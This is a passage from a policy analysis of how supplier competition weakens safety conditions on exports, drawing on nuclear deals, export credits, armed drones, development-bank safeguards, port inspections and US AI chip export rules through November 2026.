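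The evidence on accidents is less reassuring. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) worried that Russia and China were putting strategic relationships ahead of safety, security and liability for damage as they competed for a shrinking number of orders. The Nuclear Suppliers Group does little about these matters. Its members share a strong interest in keeping more countries from getting nuclear weapons, but a weaker one in how well customers train their reactor operators.

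### Saudi Arabia in 2026

For more than a decade, the United States asked Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol and give up enrichment and reprocessing in return for nuclear cooperation. The United Arab Emirates had given up both technologies in 2009, and American officials called its agreement the "gold standard". The Saudis refused. As early as 2018, Volpe and Miller, in *Geostrategic Nuclear Exports*, doubted that insisting on the gold standard was the best way to counter Russia and China in Saudi Arabia.

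The agreement that the two governments signed in July 2026 drops both demands. After a two-year joint study, they may agree to enrichment in Saudi Arabia to 5 per cent, the level that ordinary reactors use. After another study, the limit could rise to 20 per cent, which is most of the way to weapons-grade in terms of the work required. A special arrangement gives the IAEA short-notice access to sites involved in the cooperation, but apparently not to undeclared ones. The United States has nuclear cooperation agreements with 51 countries where the Additional Protocol is in force and only two where it is not, according to FDD's *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026). (FDD, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, is a Washington research institute.)

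American officials have justified the Saudi-U.S. nuclear deal partly by pointing to competition. In a report to Congress, the government complained of indecision "that our competitors have capitalized on", according to PBS's *Proposed Saudi-U.S. deal could allow uranium enrichment, arms control experts warn*. A supporter of the deal wrote for the Atlantic Council that the only question had been whether the Saudis would work with the United States and its allies or with Russia or China.

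Suppliers are competing to sell reactors to Saudi Arabia, which has asked Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies to bid for its first two. There is little sign of similar competition over enrichment technology. FDD knows of no public evidence that Russia or China offered it to the Saudis. The Arms Control Association notes that neither has supplied any, despite existing nuclear cooperation with the kingdom, and that the suppliers' guidelines should stop them from doing so. Since 2011 these guidelines have called for the Additional Protocol, or suitable safeguards agreed with the IAEA in the meantime, before a member sells enrichment technology. The guidelines are not binding, and Washington could try to argue that its special arrangement qualifies.

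The common rules for reactors are looser than the terms the United States wanted. A member may sell a reactor to a country that has accepted ordinary full-scope safeguards, which Saudi Arabia did in 2024. Rivals could therefore offer reactors without requiring the Additional Protocol or a ban on enrichment and still comply with the agreement, so a buyer with other bidders could resist those American demands. But the United States then also opened enrichment to negotiation, which no rival is known to have done.

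The United States certainly had other motives. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promises American jobs and a decades-long partnership worth billions of dollars, and says the agreement upholds the highest standards of non-proliferation. The Saudis agreed to work with "qualified suppliers", a term that favours American companies. President Trump has said the deal depends on Saudi Arabia recognising Israel, although the text does not mention this. As with the chips for the UAE, the United States relaxed a safety condition and gained a commercial one.

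The concession may spread. The UAE's 2009 agreement allows it to ask for new terms if the United States gives another country in the Middle East a better deal. Russia and China may also decide to offer enrichment, now that holding back could put them at a disadvantage against an American offer. The United States has not yet transferred any enrichment technology and could still refuse to after the studies. The Saudi agreement was due to take effect in December 2026, though the Democrats who won control of Congress in November could make it hard to carry out, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026).

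### Export credits

An export credit is a loan or guarantee that helps a foreign customer buy goods from the lender's country. A government that wants its companies to win a contract can offer a lower interest rate or more years to repay. If other governments do the same, none of them gains an advantage, and their taxpayers subsidise the buyer.

In 1978, the main exporting countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, agreed to limit how generous their export credits could be. Their Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits requires the buyer to pay at least 15 per cent up front, sets minimum interest rates and minimum charges for risk, and caps the repayment period. Unlike safety conditions, these rules limit the lender's generosity, but the lender has the same temptation to relax them because easier terms win orders.

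A member that wants to depart from the Arrangement's rules must notify the others, who may match its offer. Matching removes the advantage immediately and applies only to that deal, so one breach need not end the whole agreement. The World Trade Organization gives members another reason to comply, because it exempts credits that follow the Arrangement's interest-rate rules from its ban on export subsidies. Every member also saves money by complying, so the temptation to break the rules is fairly small.

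China never joined the OECD Arrangement on export credits. It became the world's largest provider of export credits in the 2010s, and it does not have to tell other lenders its terms. The US Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports, estimated that the Arrangement covered nearly all official export credit in 1999 but only about a third by 2013. Both China's lending and members' use of other kinds of finance that the rules did not cover contributed to this fall.

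Members could match Chinese terms when they found out about them. In 2011 the Export-Import Bank offered Pakistan a loan for 150 American locomotives on terms copied from a Chinese offer. But matching offers one deal at a time is a poor substitute for a common rule. In 2012 the United States and China set up talks on new rules that would cover both. China had little reason to accept limits and disclosure while its loans were winning contracts, and the other participants suspended the negotiations in 2020.

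In 2023 the members loosened the rules. Most loans had to be repaid within 8.5 or 10 years, depending on the buyer's country. The new limit was 15 years, or up to 22 for projects that help with climate change. Members also cut some of the charges for long loans. They wanted to compete better with lenders outside the agreement, but they also had a good case that wind farms and power grids need longer loans because they earn their money back slowly.

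The members made this change together. In terms of the formula, it let suppliers earn more while keeping the rules, which reduced the temptation to break them. Lowering a common minimum slightly weakens the rules, but the minimum may then last longer than a strict one that members abandon separately.

One rule, by contrast, became stricter. In 2015 the members restricted loans for coal-fired power stations, and in October 2021 they agreed to stop supporting new ones that did not capture their carbon emissions. China had announced a month earlier that it would build no more coal plants abroad. This removed the objection that China would take the orders, though it did not cause the agreement, since the richest members had already decided to stop.

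### Armed drones

The G7 countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to restrict exports of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It now has 35 members. Its strictest category covers unmanned craft that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and members should normally refuse to export them. The drafters had missiles in mind, but the definition also covers large drones such as the American Reaper. The rule is voluntary, and each government interprets it for itself.

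Until 2015, the United States had agreed to arm Reaper drones only for Britain. China, which is not a member, sold armed drones to Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Iraq and others that could not get American ones. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, China delivered about 280 combat drones to 17 countries in the decade to 2022, while the United States delivered a dozen, all to Britain and France.

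This is strong evidence that buyers will switch suppliers, though the regime was not always the reason they could not buy American drones. In 2014 the United States refused to sell Jordan an unarmed drone that the manufacturer had designed to fall outside the strictest category. Jordan bought armed drones from China and put them up for sale in 2019, so they may have been a disappointing substitute. A condition based on payload weight also encourages sellers to build drones that carry less. Turkey became a major exporter while belonging to the regime because its best-known armed drone carries too little to fall under the strictest rule.

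The United States also sought a broader agreement on how countries should export and use armed drones. More than 40 governments signed a short declaration in 2016. China, Russia and Israel did not, and the declaration had no means of enforcement.

Washington then asked the regime's members to relax the rule for slower drones, but could not get the necessary consensus. In July 2020 it announced that it would treat large drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as part of the less restricted category. The Reaper's top speed is well below that. In January 2025 the Biden administration gave officials more freedom to approve exports to trusted partners, and that September the Trump administration decided to review exports of large drones like those of crewed aircraft rather than missiles.

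Competition was one reason the United States relaxed its export rule, after years of complaints from American officials and manufacturers about Chinese sales. There was also a reasonable technical argument, because a drone that flies home and lands is more like an aircraft than a missile. Politics also influenced the timing of sales. The administration proposed selling armed drones to the UAE in November 2020, soon after the UAE had recognised Israel. A year later the UAE suspended talks on the wider package, which included F-35 fighters, and complained of restrictions on how it could use the F-35s. Relaxing the export rule had not removed the other American conditions, and the UAE could still refuse them.

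### Why some agreements held better

| | Nuclear technology | Export credits | Armed drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sellers outside the agreement | Pakistan and North Korea | China | China and Israel |
| What members wanted to avoid | Another country with nuclear weapons | The cost of subsidies | Nuclear-capable missiles |
| Can members see undercutting? | Usually for reactors, less so for enrichment | Yes among members, poorly for China | Usually, but they disagree about the rule |
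| Penalty | Mostly American pressure | Matching offers | None to speak of |
| Result | Strong limits on enrichment and reprocessing, with exceptions for friends | Common rules survived but covered less and loosened | Members reinterpreted the rule |

Three cases cannot show which of these features matters most, but the number of members seems to matter less than the simple formula implies. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has grown from 7 members at its first meeting to 48 now, and its rules became stricter as it grew. Most members have no enrichment plants to sell. The number of suppliers that can make a serious offer matters more, and Wired-Gov's *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* notes that only a few companies and states operate at each stage of the nuclear fuel chain.

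Shared fear seems more important. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear exports even while they had thousands of missiles aimed at each other, because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. Sellers of armed drones had no similar shared fear. A strike by a customer's drone mostly hurts people far from the seller, and the seller may even approve of it.

Fear was not enough without penalties, though. France knew the dangers of reprocessing in 1975 and still needed pressure and compensation. Whether penalties can be applied depends on which member is undercutting the others. The United States could pressure France and South Korea, but nobody has been able to pressure the United States over its dealings with India, or China over its dealings with Pakistan.

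### A common agreement on chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes something similar for advanced AI chips. Under the proposed "Secure Chips Agreement", a country could import the best chips only if an international agency had certified the country's regulation of frontier AI. The agreement would build on American export controls. It would start with a registry that gives each chip its own identity, then add random audits and a record of who has held each chip, and later use security features built into the chips. Belfield expects institutions of this kind to take years or decades to establish.

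The AI chip supply chain is in some ways better suited to supplier agreements than nuclear trade is. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The main producing countries also make different things. The Netherlands supplies the most advanced chipmaking machines, Taiwan manufactures the chips, South Korea makes most of the memory, and American companies do most of the design. The Netherlands therefore cannot undercut the United States by selling a whole AI chip, as France could by selling a whole reprocessing plant. Because a chip needs all these steps, a single country can do a lot of damage to a rule-breaker by refusing to cooperate with it.

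China is the exception, since it is trying to build the whole chain itself. For now, Huawei makes too few chips to take many customers from suppliers who insist on conditions. In the formula, a is still close to 10. An agreement without China could hold at first and then come under strain as Chinese production grows, much as the OECD Arrangement did.

Cheating would be harder to detect with chips than with reactors. A reactor takes years to build and stays where it is, but chips can be smuggled, and data centres can rent them out to customers on other continents. A registry would help against smuggling but do little about renting. Belfield also assumes that frontier AI will keep needing huge concentrations of computing power, and accepts that the case for these institutions would be much weaker otherwise.

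Of these features, fear is the one most obviously missing from the chip trade. Governments worry about AI, but no customer has yet used imported chips in a way that shocked suppliers as India's nuclear test did in 1974. The certification rule would also require the United States to refuse chips to friendly governments that do not meet it. In July 2026 the United States instead dropped the licence requirement for approved buyers in the UAE.

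## Conditions that buyers and new suppliers accept by choice

A condition that also protects the buyer, such as good security, can survive competition. Suppliers also sometimes adopt conditions that no agreement requires. For example, the China-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) wrote environmental and social rules for its borrowers.

### Who gets the benefit

A condition can benefit the buyer by preventing accidents, keeping out thieves or opening markets that would otherwise be closed to the buyer. Let s be the value of these private benefits and c the full cost of compliance. The burden k in the buyer's test is then c − s. The test leaves out e, the benefit to everyone else, such as people who live downstream of a dam.

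Suppose three conditions each cost 12 to meet and the buyer's limit is 5, as in the earlier example of security.

| Condition | s | e | k | Buyer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly protects the buyer | 14 | 2 | −2 | Would do it anyway |
| Protects both | 8 | 20 | 4 | Accepts it |
| Protects only outsiders | 0 | 50 | 12 | Goes to the rival |

The buyer rejects only the condition that does the most good. Nobody has to check that the buyer complies with the condition that protects it, because dropping that condition would leave the buyer 2 worse off. Breaking the mixed condition would leave the buyer 4 better off, so that one needs some enforcement.

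Outsiders can get the buyer to accept a condition that protects only them if they control something it wants. Suppose they admit only compliant buyers to their market, and admission is worth 8 to the buyer. The condition's k then falls from 12 to 4, and the buyer accepts it. Market access is a private benefit to the buyer, but it supports the condition only as long as outsiders are willing to exclude buyers that don't comply.

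The outsiders may include the buyer's own citizens. When a government buys the product, s is what its leaders gain, and they may gain nothing from open budgets or limits on police surveillance. This fits McLean's results on World Bank conditions for public administration.

### Why a China-led bank adopted safeguards

The AIIB approved its environmental and social framework in February 2016, a month after it opened. The bank sorts projects into four categories, partly by risk, and the category determines how much environmental and social assessment the client must do. The riskiest projects need a full impact assessment, and separate standards cover resettlement and Indigenous peoples.

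According to The People's Map's *Is the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank a Responsible Investor?* (2021), the adviser in charge of drafting the framework had worked at the World Bank for more than 25 years and had developed safeguard policies there. The resulting framework was a scaled-back version of the rules at the World Bank and similar lenders.

The AIIB had its own reasons to want such rules. A development bank raises much of its money by selling bonds, and a good credit rating lets it borrow cheaply. In the summer of 2017 the leading agencies gave the AIIB the same triple-A rating as the World Bank, according to the Centre for Financial Accountability's *AIIB a multilateral bank where China sets the rules*. *The Beijing-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (Horta and Wang, 2023) calls the participation of Europe's largest economies critical to that rating. European governments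 would have found it hard to defend joining a bank without safeguards.

However, they signed up in 2015, before the framework was final, so they were relying on a promise. Ratings also depend on a bank's capital and how firmly its members support it. The safeguards probably helped the AIIB borrow cheaply, but only indirectly.

Working with established lenders was another reason. Under a 2016 agreement, the World Bank prepared and supervised its joint projects with the AIIB according to World Bank rules. The Heinrich Böll Foundation observed that the AIIB's early reliance on projects led by other banks helped people see it as those banks' equal. This also saved the new bank, which had few staff, a lot of work.

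Huikuri and Shim (2026), in *Not Two Worlds*, examined all 354 AIIB projects and found that the bank was more likely to lend to countries that already borrowed from the World Bank. They conclude that the bank targets these countries deliberately. If the erosion argument is right, a lender pursuing a rival's clients should ask for less than the rival does.

The World Bank was to lend $300 million and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) $200 million for Amaravati, a planned state capital in India. Farmers complained to the World Bank's inspection panel about how the state was acquiring their land, and in 2019 India withdrew its request for World Bank money. The AIIB could have gone ahead under its own looser rules, but it pulled out. It may have been protecting its reputation, or it may not have wanted to supervise the building of a city without the World Bank's help.

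Critics say the framework leaves too much room for discretion. The AIIB may let clients follow the host country's laws instead of its own standards, according to Asia Society's *Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) Environmental and Social Framework (ESF)*. When the bank invested through capital markets, it relied on ratings of companies' environmental and social records. Inclusive Development International (2020) objected that these ratings assess an institution's past, not the risks of a particular project.

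The clearest test is a project that the AIIB financed without another development bank. In 2021 United Nations human rights experts reported evictions and intimidation at Mandalika, an Indonesian tourism development for which the AIIB had lent about $248 million. The bank replied that it had found no evidence of coercion. It revised its framework in May 2021, and its *ESF Fact Sheet* says it had promised in 2016 to review the rules after three years. The bank had good reasons to write safeguards that members and investors can read, but weaker reasons to enforce them against a client, because the villagers who would benefit do not buy its bonds.

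### Chinese lenders after troubled projects

China's own state lenders also tightened their safeguards. Parks (2024) presented the evidence to a committee of the US House of Representatives in *Competing with Belt and Road 2.0*. Parks directs AidData, a research lab at the American university William & Mary that has tracked nearly 21,000 Chinese-financed projects. By 2021, nearly 60 per cent of newly approved infrastructure projects had strong environmental, social and governance (ESG) safeguards on paper. The yearly rate of significant ESG risks in the infrastructure portfolio fell from 63 per cent in 2018 to 33 per cent in 2021.

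Part of that fall may have little to do with how well anyone runs a project. Parks reports that Chinese lenders moved money away from high-risk countries, which lowers the rate even if every project stays the same. Problems at newer projects may also have had less time to come to light. The qualification "on paper" is important too, because World Bank borrowers often broke their written promises.

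Still, the lenders had reason to change. Between 60 and 80 per cent of China's overseas lending was supporting countries in financial distress, and public approval of China in the developing world had dropped from 56 to 40 per cent. Lenders also lose money when protests stop a power station, so they gain from safeguards that prevent such protests. China also came to rely on other lenders' checks. Half of its non-emergency lending now goes through syndicated loans, which several lenders fund together, and more than 80 per cent of these involve Western commercial banks or multilateral institutions.

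The safeguards seem to have put little burden on borrowers. AidData found that projects with strong safeguards did not face substantially longer delays than projects with weak ones. Chinese-financed infrastructure took 2.7 years on average, while similar projects at the multilateral development banks typically took 5 to 10 years. So those banks may be slow more because of their procedures than because of their safeguards. Parks adds that governing elites in developing countries want enough protection to avoid unreasonable risks, not "gold standard" safeguards. Chinese lenders seem to have aimed for about that lower level.

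### Inspecting ships in port

Every merchant ship is registered with a country, its flag state, which is responsible for enforcing safety rules on board. Countries earn fees from registration, and some accept almost any ship. Luo, Fan and Li report in *Flag Choice Behaviour in the World Merchant Fleet* that the share of ships flying a flag other than their owner's rose from 21.6 per cent in the 1970s to 67 per cent in 2008. The registries are the suppliers here, and the shipowners are the buyers, who can leave a strict registry by changing their paperwork.

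Other countries often suffer the consequences of lax ship registries. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. In 1982, fourteen European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum, agreeing to inspect foreign ships in their ports against international standards. Inspectors can detain a ship until its owner repairs it and can ban one that keeps failing. They hold every flag to the same standard, so an owner who needs to unload in Rotterdam cannot avoid it by switching to a laxer registry. The port state has no registration fees to lose, and *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections* (Mejia, Cariou and Wolff, 2010) points out that the separation between flag state and port state makes the system credible.

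The Paris MoU's member authorities carried out 16,508 inspections in 2024, found faults in 9,677 of them and detained 665 ships, according to the MoU's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). They also put flags on a white, grey or black list based on detentions over three years. Inspectors detained Liberian-flagged ships in about 4 per cent of inspections and Cameroonian-flagged ships in about 30 per cent.

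Ships from white-listed flags can qualify for less frequent inspection, so a registry can attract owners by having a good record. Luo and colleagues had classed both Liberia and Panama as registries that take virtually any ship, but Liberia is now on the white list and Panama on the grey one. Strictness can evidently help a registry compete once someone else penalizes lax registries.

Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008), in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, measured how inspections affected individual ships, using 4,080 observations from Sweden between 1996 and 2001. In 874 repeat inspections, inspectors reported 63 per cent fewer deficiencies than the time before. Some of that drop would probably have happened anyway, since a ship with an unusually bad result tends to do better next time. Around the Indian Ocean, by contrast, Mejia and colleagues found that the average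 number of deficiencies in 42,071 inspections rose from 2.3 in 2002 to a peak of 3.4 in 2008, though this may be because inspectors became stricter.

Accidents matter more than deficiencies but are harder to study because they are rare. Knapp and Franses (2007), in *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections*, combined 183,819 inspections with accident records and could measure an effect only on very serious accidents. Knapp, Bijwaard and Heij (2011), in *Estimated incident cost savings in shipping due to inspections*, put the average saving per inspection at $70,000 to $190,000, but the median at only $20,000 to $45,000. A minority of ships therefore account for much of the benefit. Owners who maintain their ships receive only part of these savings, because insurers pay for much of the damage to the ship itself and pollution mostly harms other people.

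Shipowners also try to avoid inspection. Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, followed 7,500 vessels and found that those in poor condition were more likely to change flag. Owners can avoid port inspection entirely by staying out of ports, as the "shadow fleet" of tankers carrying Russian oil does when it passes through European waters.

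Some ships fly the flag of a country that never registered them. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, has identified 587 of these ships, according to *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (Schuler, 2026). On 4 December 2026, France, Britain and more than 20 partners agreed to board more of the shadow fleet's ships, as gCaptain's *More Than 20 Nations Agree to Step Up Boardings* (2026) reported. Boarding ships at sea takes far more effort than waiting for them in port. The Paris system depends on owners wanting access to European ports, so it has little influence over those who can trade without that access.

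### When large markets raise standards

Importing countries can use the same power over goods. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how large, rich markets can raise standards elsewhere, which he called the California effect. American law let California limit car exhaust more strictly than the rest of the country. Carmakers would not give up such a large market, so they designed cleaner cars and then had less reason to oppose similar limits elsewhere. In 1990 Congress brought national standards close to California's. German carmakers, which already sold cleaner cars in the United States, supported stricter European rules that their French and Italian rivals would find harder to meet.

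For the effect to work, producers must need the market, and its government must want strict rules and be able to check compliance. Some producers should also gain from imposing the same rules on their rivals. The effect works better for products than for production methods, because an importing country can test a car more easily than it can inspect a foreign factory. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who studied the European Union's similar influence, added that making one version for the whole world must be cheaper than making several.

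Hormone-treated beef is a counterexample. The European Community banned imports of it in 1989, but the United States kept its own rules, challenged the ban under trade law and let some ranchers raise hormone-free cattle for Europe. Carmakers have also sold different versions of the same model in different markets. When the safety organisation Global NCAP crash-tested five cars popular in India in 2014, all five scored zero stars for adult protection, though some of their makers sold much safer versions in Europe.

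AI services are even easier to divide by country, because a developer can filter a hosted model's answers strictly in one and loosely in another at little extra cost. The European Union's AI Act requires developers who offer the most capable general-purpose models there to assess and reduce serious risks. Testing a model before release covers every market, so risk assessments may spread more easily than filters. But a developer with no European customers has little reason to adopt either.

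### AI conditions one by one

Most buyers want data security. A ministry that keeps tax or medical records on rented machines wants encryption and vetted staff whether or not its supplier requires them. Buyers and suppliers are more likely to disagree over confidential computing, because hiding data from the supplier also makes misuse harder to detect.

Buyers benefit directly from preventing some kinds of theft. A buyer loses its chips if thieves take them, so buyers will probably guard hardware for their own sake. They may guard a model's weights only as well as the contract requires, because a buyer still has a working model after thieves copy the weights from its data centre. The loss falls on the developer and anyone the thieves later harm.

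Rules against diversion are different because the buyer may profit from diversion. A data centre that turns away a forbidden customer loses that customer's rent, while most of the benefit of refusing goes to the United States. Washington can make compliance worthwhile by allowing only compliant buyers to get more chips, but that reward becomes less valuable as Huawei's chips improve.

An audit may help a buyer that has customers of its own. A data centre operator can show a clean report to banks, hospitals or foreign cloud companies that are deciding where to put their data. G42's American-approved security standards may win it business this way. A government that runs AI only for its own use has no customers to reassure, and may suspect the auditor of spying.

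Limits on surveillance and military use protect dissidents, minorities and neighbouring countries. A government whose laws already forbid these uses gives up nothing by accepting the limits. But if a government wants AI for these uses, the limits remove most of the product's value, and outsiders would have to offer or withhold something very large to change its mind.

Safeguards against biological misuse mostly protect other people, because an engineered epidemic would cross borders. A country with 1 per cent of the world's population might bear about 1 per cent of the harm. If a safeguard prevents 500 units of expected harm, that country gains 5 and everyone else gains 495. But the safeguard is a small burden for most buyers, since few of them need help with dangerous pathogens. If the country loses 3 units through refused requests, it is still better off accepting the safeguard. A company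 that ignores the public benefit faces a k of 3, still below its limit of 5.

Such a safeguard could therefore survive when suppliers compete for most customers, even if those customers hardly value it. It is a much greater burden on vaccine researchers, since a clumsy filter may block answers useful to them, and on anyone who wants to make a weapon. A supplier could check who the researchers are and give them wider access, but a would-be weapon maker needs only one supplier without the safeguard.

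## Conditions on chips and computing power

The United States has changed its terms for exporting AI chips at least five times since January 2025. Some changes added safety conditions and others removed them, but safety was seldom the main reason.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The first change was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Its top tier held 18 close allies and partners in chip production, whose companies could install unlimited numbers of advanced chips in those countries. The bottom tier held countries under US arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, which could expect to be refused chips. The middle tier held all other countries, including India, Israel, Switzerland and Yemen.

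Through 2027, each middle-tier country could import chips equivalent to 49,901 Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of the time. CSIS calculated that this came to about 13,000 of the newer GB300s. Orders of up to 1,699 H100s did not need a licence or count towards the cap. Nor did chips for companies the US government had approved in advance, according to BIS.

Approval would have let a middle-tier company install the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025 and 320,000 by the end of 2027. To get it, the company had to meet strict security requirements, satisfy four US government departments and show that it was cutting its dependence on Chinese suppliers. Approved American companies had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country.

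Unlike the caps, the staff vetting, the reporting on installed chips and the protections for model weights were safety conditions. CSIS describes the aim of the caps as keeping the middle tier at least a generation behind the frontier. But the caps gave companies a reason to accept the security requirements, because meeting those requirements was how a company got past the caps. When the United States dropped the caps, it lost this way of persuading buyers to improve their security.

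### Why the rule failed

In May 2025, days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to a later rule, the announcement came amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies.

Both industry and some American allies objected to the rules. Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have put it over the 7 per cent limit. One of its executives published three increasingly angry blog posts in seven weeks. Poland and the Baltic states, which had strongly supported American security policy, were offended to be placed in the middle tier.

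Competition from China is a weaker explanation. CSIS judged that Huawei was one to two generations behind and could not replace Nvidia in the short term. It worried more that, over time, middle-tier countries might jointly build AI systems that were good enough for their needs, or rely on open-weight models, which the rule did not control. Either would have reduced American influence even if no country bought Chinese chips.

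The bureau's announcement cited the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with second-tier countries, which also suggests that lobbying and allied protest mattered most. Lobbying overlaps with fear of Chinese competition, because the companies' favourite argument was that customers would turn to China. But the administration's later behaviour makes it hard to believe that it greatly feared losing those customers.

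Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a blog that follows federal regulation, reported that BIS sent a replacement rule to the White House for review in February 2026. BIS had promised "a more streamlined framework". The draft based its licensing requirements on how much computing power a buyer planned to install and demanded foreign investment, according to 3DTested's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. The demand for investment suggests that the government did not expect its customers to leave. The draft disappeared from the review system in March, and an official said it had never got beyond an early stage.

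The Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS formally removed most of it. Until then, companies could not be sure which parts still reflected government policy.

### The Gulf deals

While it had no general rule to enforce, the United States made separate deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia. These are the main terms that are public:

| Term | Who must meet it | Main purpose |
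|---|---|---|
| Prevent the diversion of American technology | UAE | Safety and rivalry with China |
| Meet agreed security standards in data centres | G42 | Safety |
| Meet "rigorous" security and reporting requirements | G42 and Humain | Safety |
| Reserve compute for American cloud companies and approved providers, and check their customers | Abu Dhabi campus | Safety, rivalry and commerce |
| Invest in American data centres as large as those in the UAE | UAE | Commerce |

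Saudi Arabia also promised to invest almost $1 trillion in the United States in the same week that Washington approved Humain's chips. No published term makes the chips depend on that promise, but it may have helped win the approval.

In November 2025 G42 and Humain each received permission to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, or about 130,000 H100s by CSIS's conversion. That is nearly three times the Diffusion Rule's cap for a whole country, but not far from what the rule would have allowed an approved company. Apart from the investments, the security requirements changed more than the number of chips allowed. The Diffusion Rule published its requirements and applied them to every applicant, while those for G42 and Humain are secret.

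Secrecy makes it easier for the supplier to grant concessions, because other buyers cannot demand the same treatment if they don't know what G42 agreed to. The World Bank may have had a similar reason to favour the AIIB's founders through project ratings rather than lighter conditions. Secrecy also means outsiders might never learn that a condition had been dropped.

The July 2026 exemption for the UAE was public, and it is the clearest case of the United States giving up safety conditions on chips. Competition does not explain the timing very well, because Huawei was selling every Ascend 910C it could make to buyers in China that summer. The UAE had invested heavily in the United States and largely sided with it against China, and the exemption looks more like a reward for that than an attempt to keep a customer. It did not cover Saudi Arabia, so the conditions on Humain presumably still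 apply.

### Subsidies for American AI

The United States can also make its offer more attractive instead of removing conditions. The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, promises selected groups of companies federal financing, faster export licences and diplomatic help. A subsidy, like the price cut in the earlier example, can compensate the buyer for accepting a condition.

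Funding for the programme is limited, however. IFP estimates that the two agencies likely to finance it have about $305 billion to spend over six years, which must also cover their other projects, such as roads and mines. By comparison, America's largest cloud companies were expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone.

In 2026 the Commerce Department published its first call for proposals. Groups of companies had until 30 June to submit bids to supply a complete range of AI products, from chips to applications. A second track, for groups formed to meet a particular buyer's needs, was to follow. Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* criticized the call for naming no target countries and for explaining its four selection factors in fewer than 70 words.

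The first project the government promoted under the programme was a data centre in South Korea, a close ally that already bought from American companies. Just Security suggested, on this basis, that the programme might subsidise deals that would have happened anyway. If so, the programme would do little to protect safety conditions, which are at risk only where the buyer could turn to another supplier.

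That option can also come from a country other than China. France put its national health data on Microsoft's cloud. After years of controversy over whether the US government could see the data, it moved to a French provider. A cheap loan from Washington may even make the American offer less appealing to a buyer worried about US access.

The programme's safety conditions are still mostly suggestions. IFP wants customer checks, cybersecurity requirements and anti-smuggling measures in any package that gives foreigners direct access to large amounts of computing power. *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, would require safeguards that vary with a company's role. Just Security was still recommending similar measures after the call came out, which suggests the call had not settled the matter.

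### The rule of November 2026

The rule that formally ended most of the Diffusion Rule also added restrictions. It requires exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster points out that the data centre can be anywhere in the world.

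"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold equals about 760 H100s, or 200 GB300s. Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72, so a data centre that rents three full racks to Chinese companies exceeds the threshold.

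The rule closes several loopholes, according to Morrison Foerster. An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's work across several sites, because data centres that share their workload over a network count as one. The rule also applies to chips already abroad if their owner later starts renting them to Chinese companies. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

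The separate licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia also applies to Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. These reports are monthly, and countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or further licence rules (Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026). Singapore said it was reviewing the rule (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers*, 2026).

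BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing restrictions. Those restrictions are mainly about keeping China behind in AI. The rule does not stop a Malaysian company from using its own chips for surveillance, or require it to check whether the models it trains have dangerous abilities. The duty to identify customers is partly a safety condition, because it could help to catch criminals as well as Chinese companies. A supplier that didn't care which country led in AI would have little reason to limit Chinese customers.

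The rule still fits poorly with the erosion argument, especially because it covers Brazil and Indonesia. IFP calls them "swing states" that want to keep their options open between Washington and Beijing, and the United States was willing to annoy them anyway.

Domestic politics strongly influenced the rule. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before the rule came out, after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the Treasury secretary had just criticised the Commerce Department for acting too slowly against Megaspeed. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

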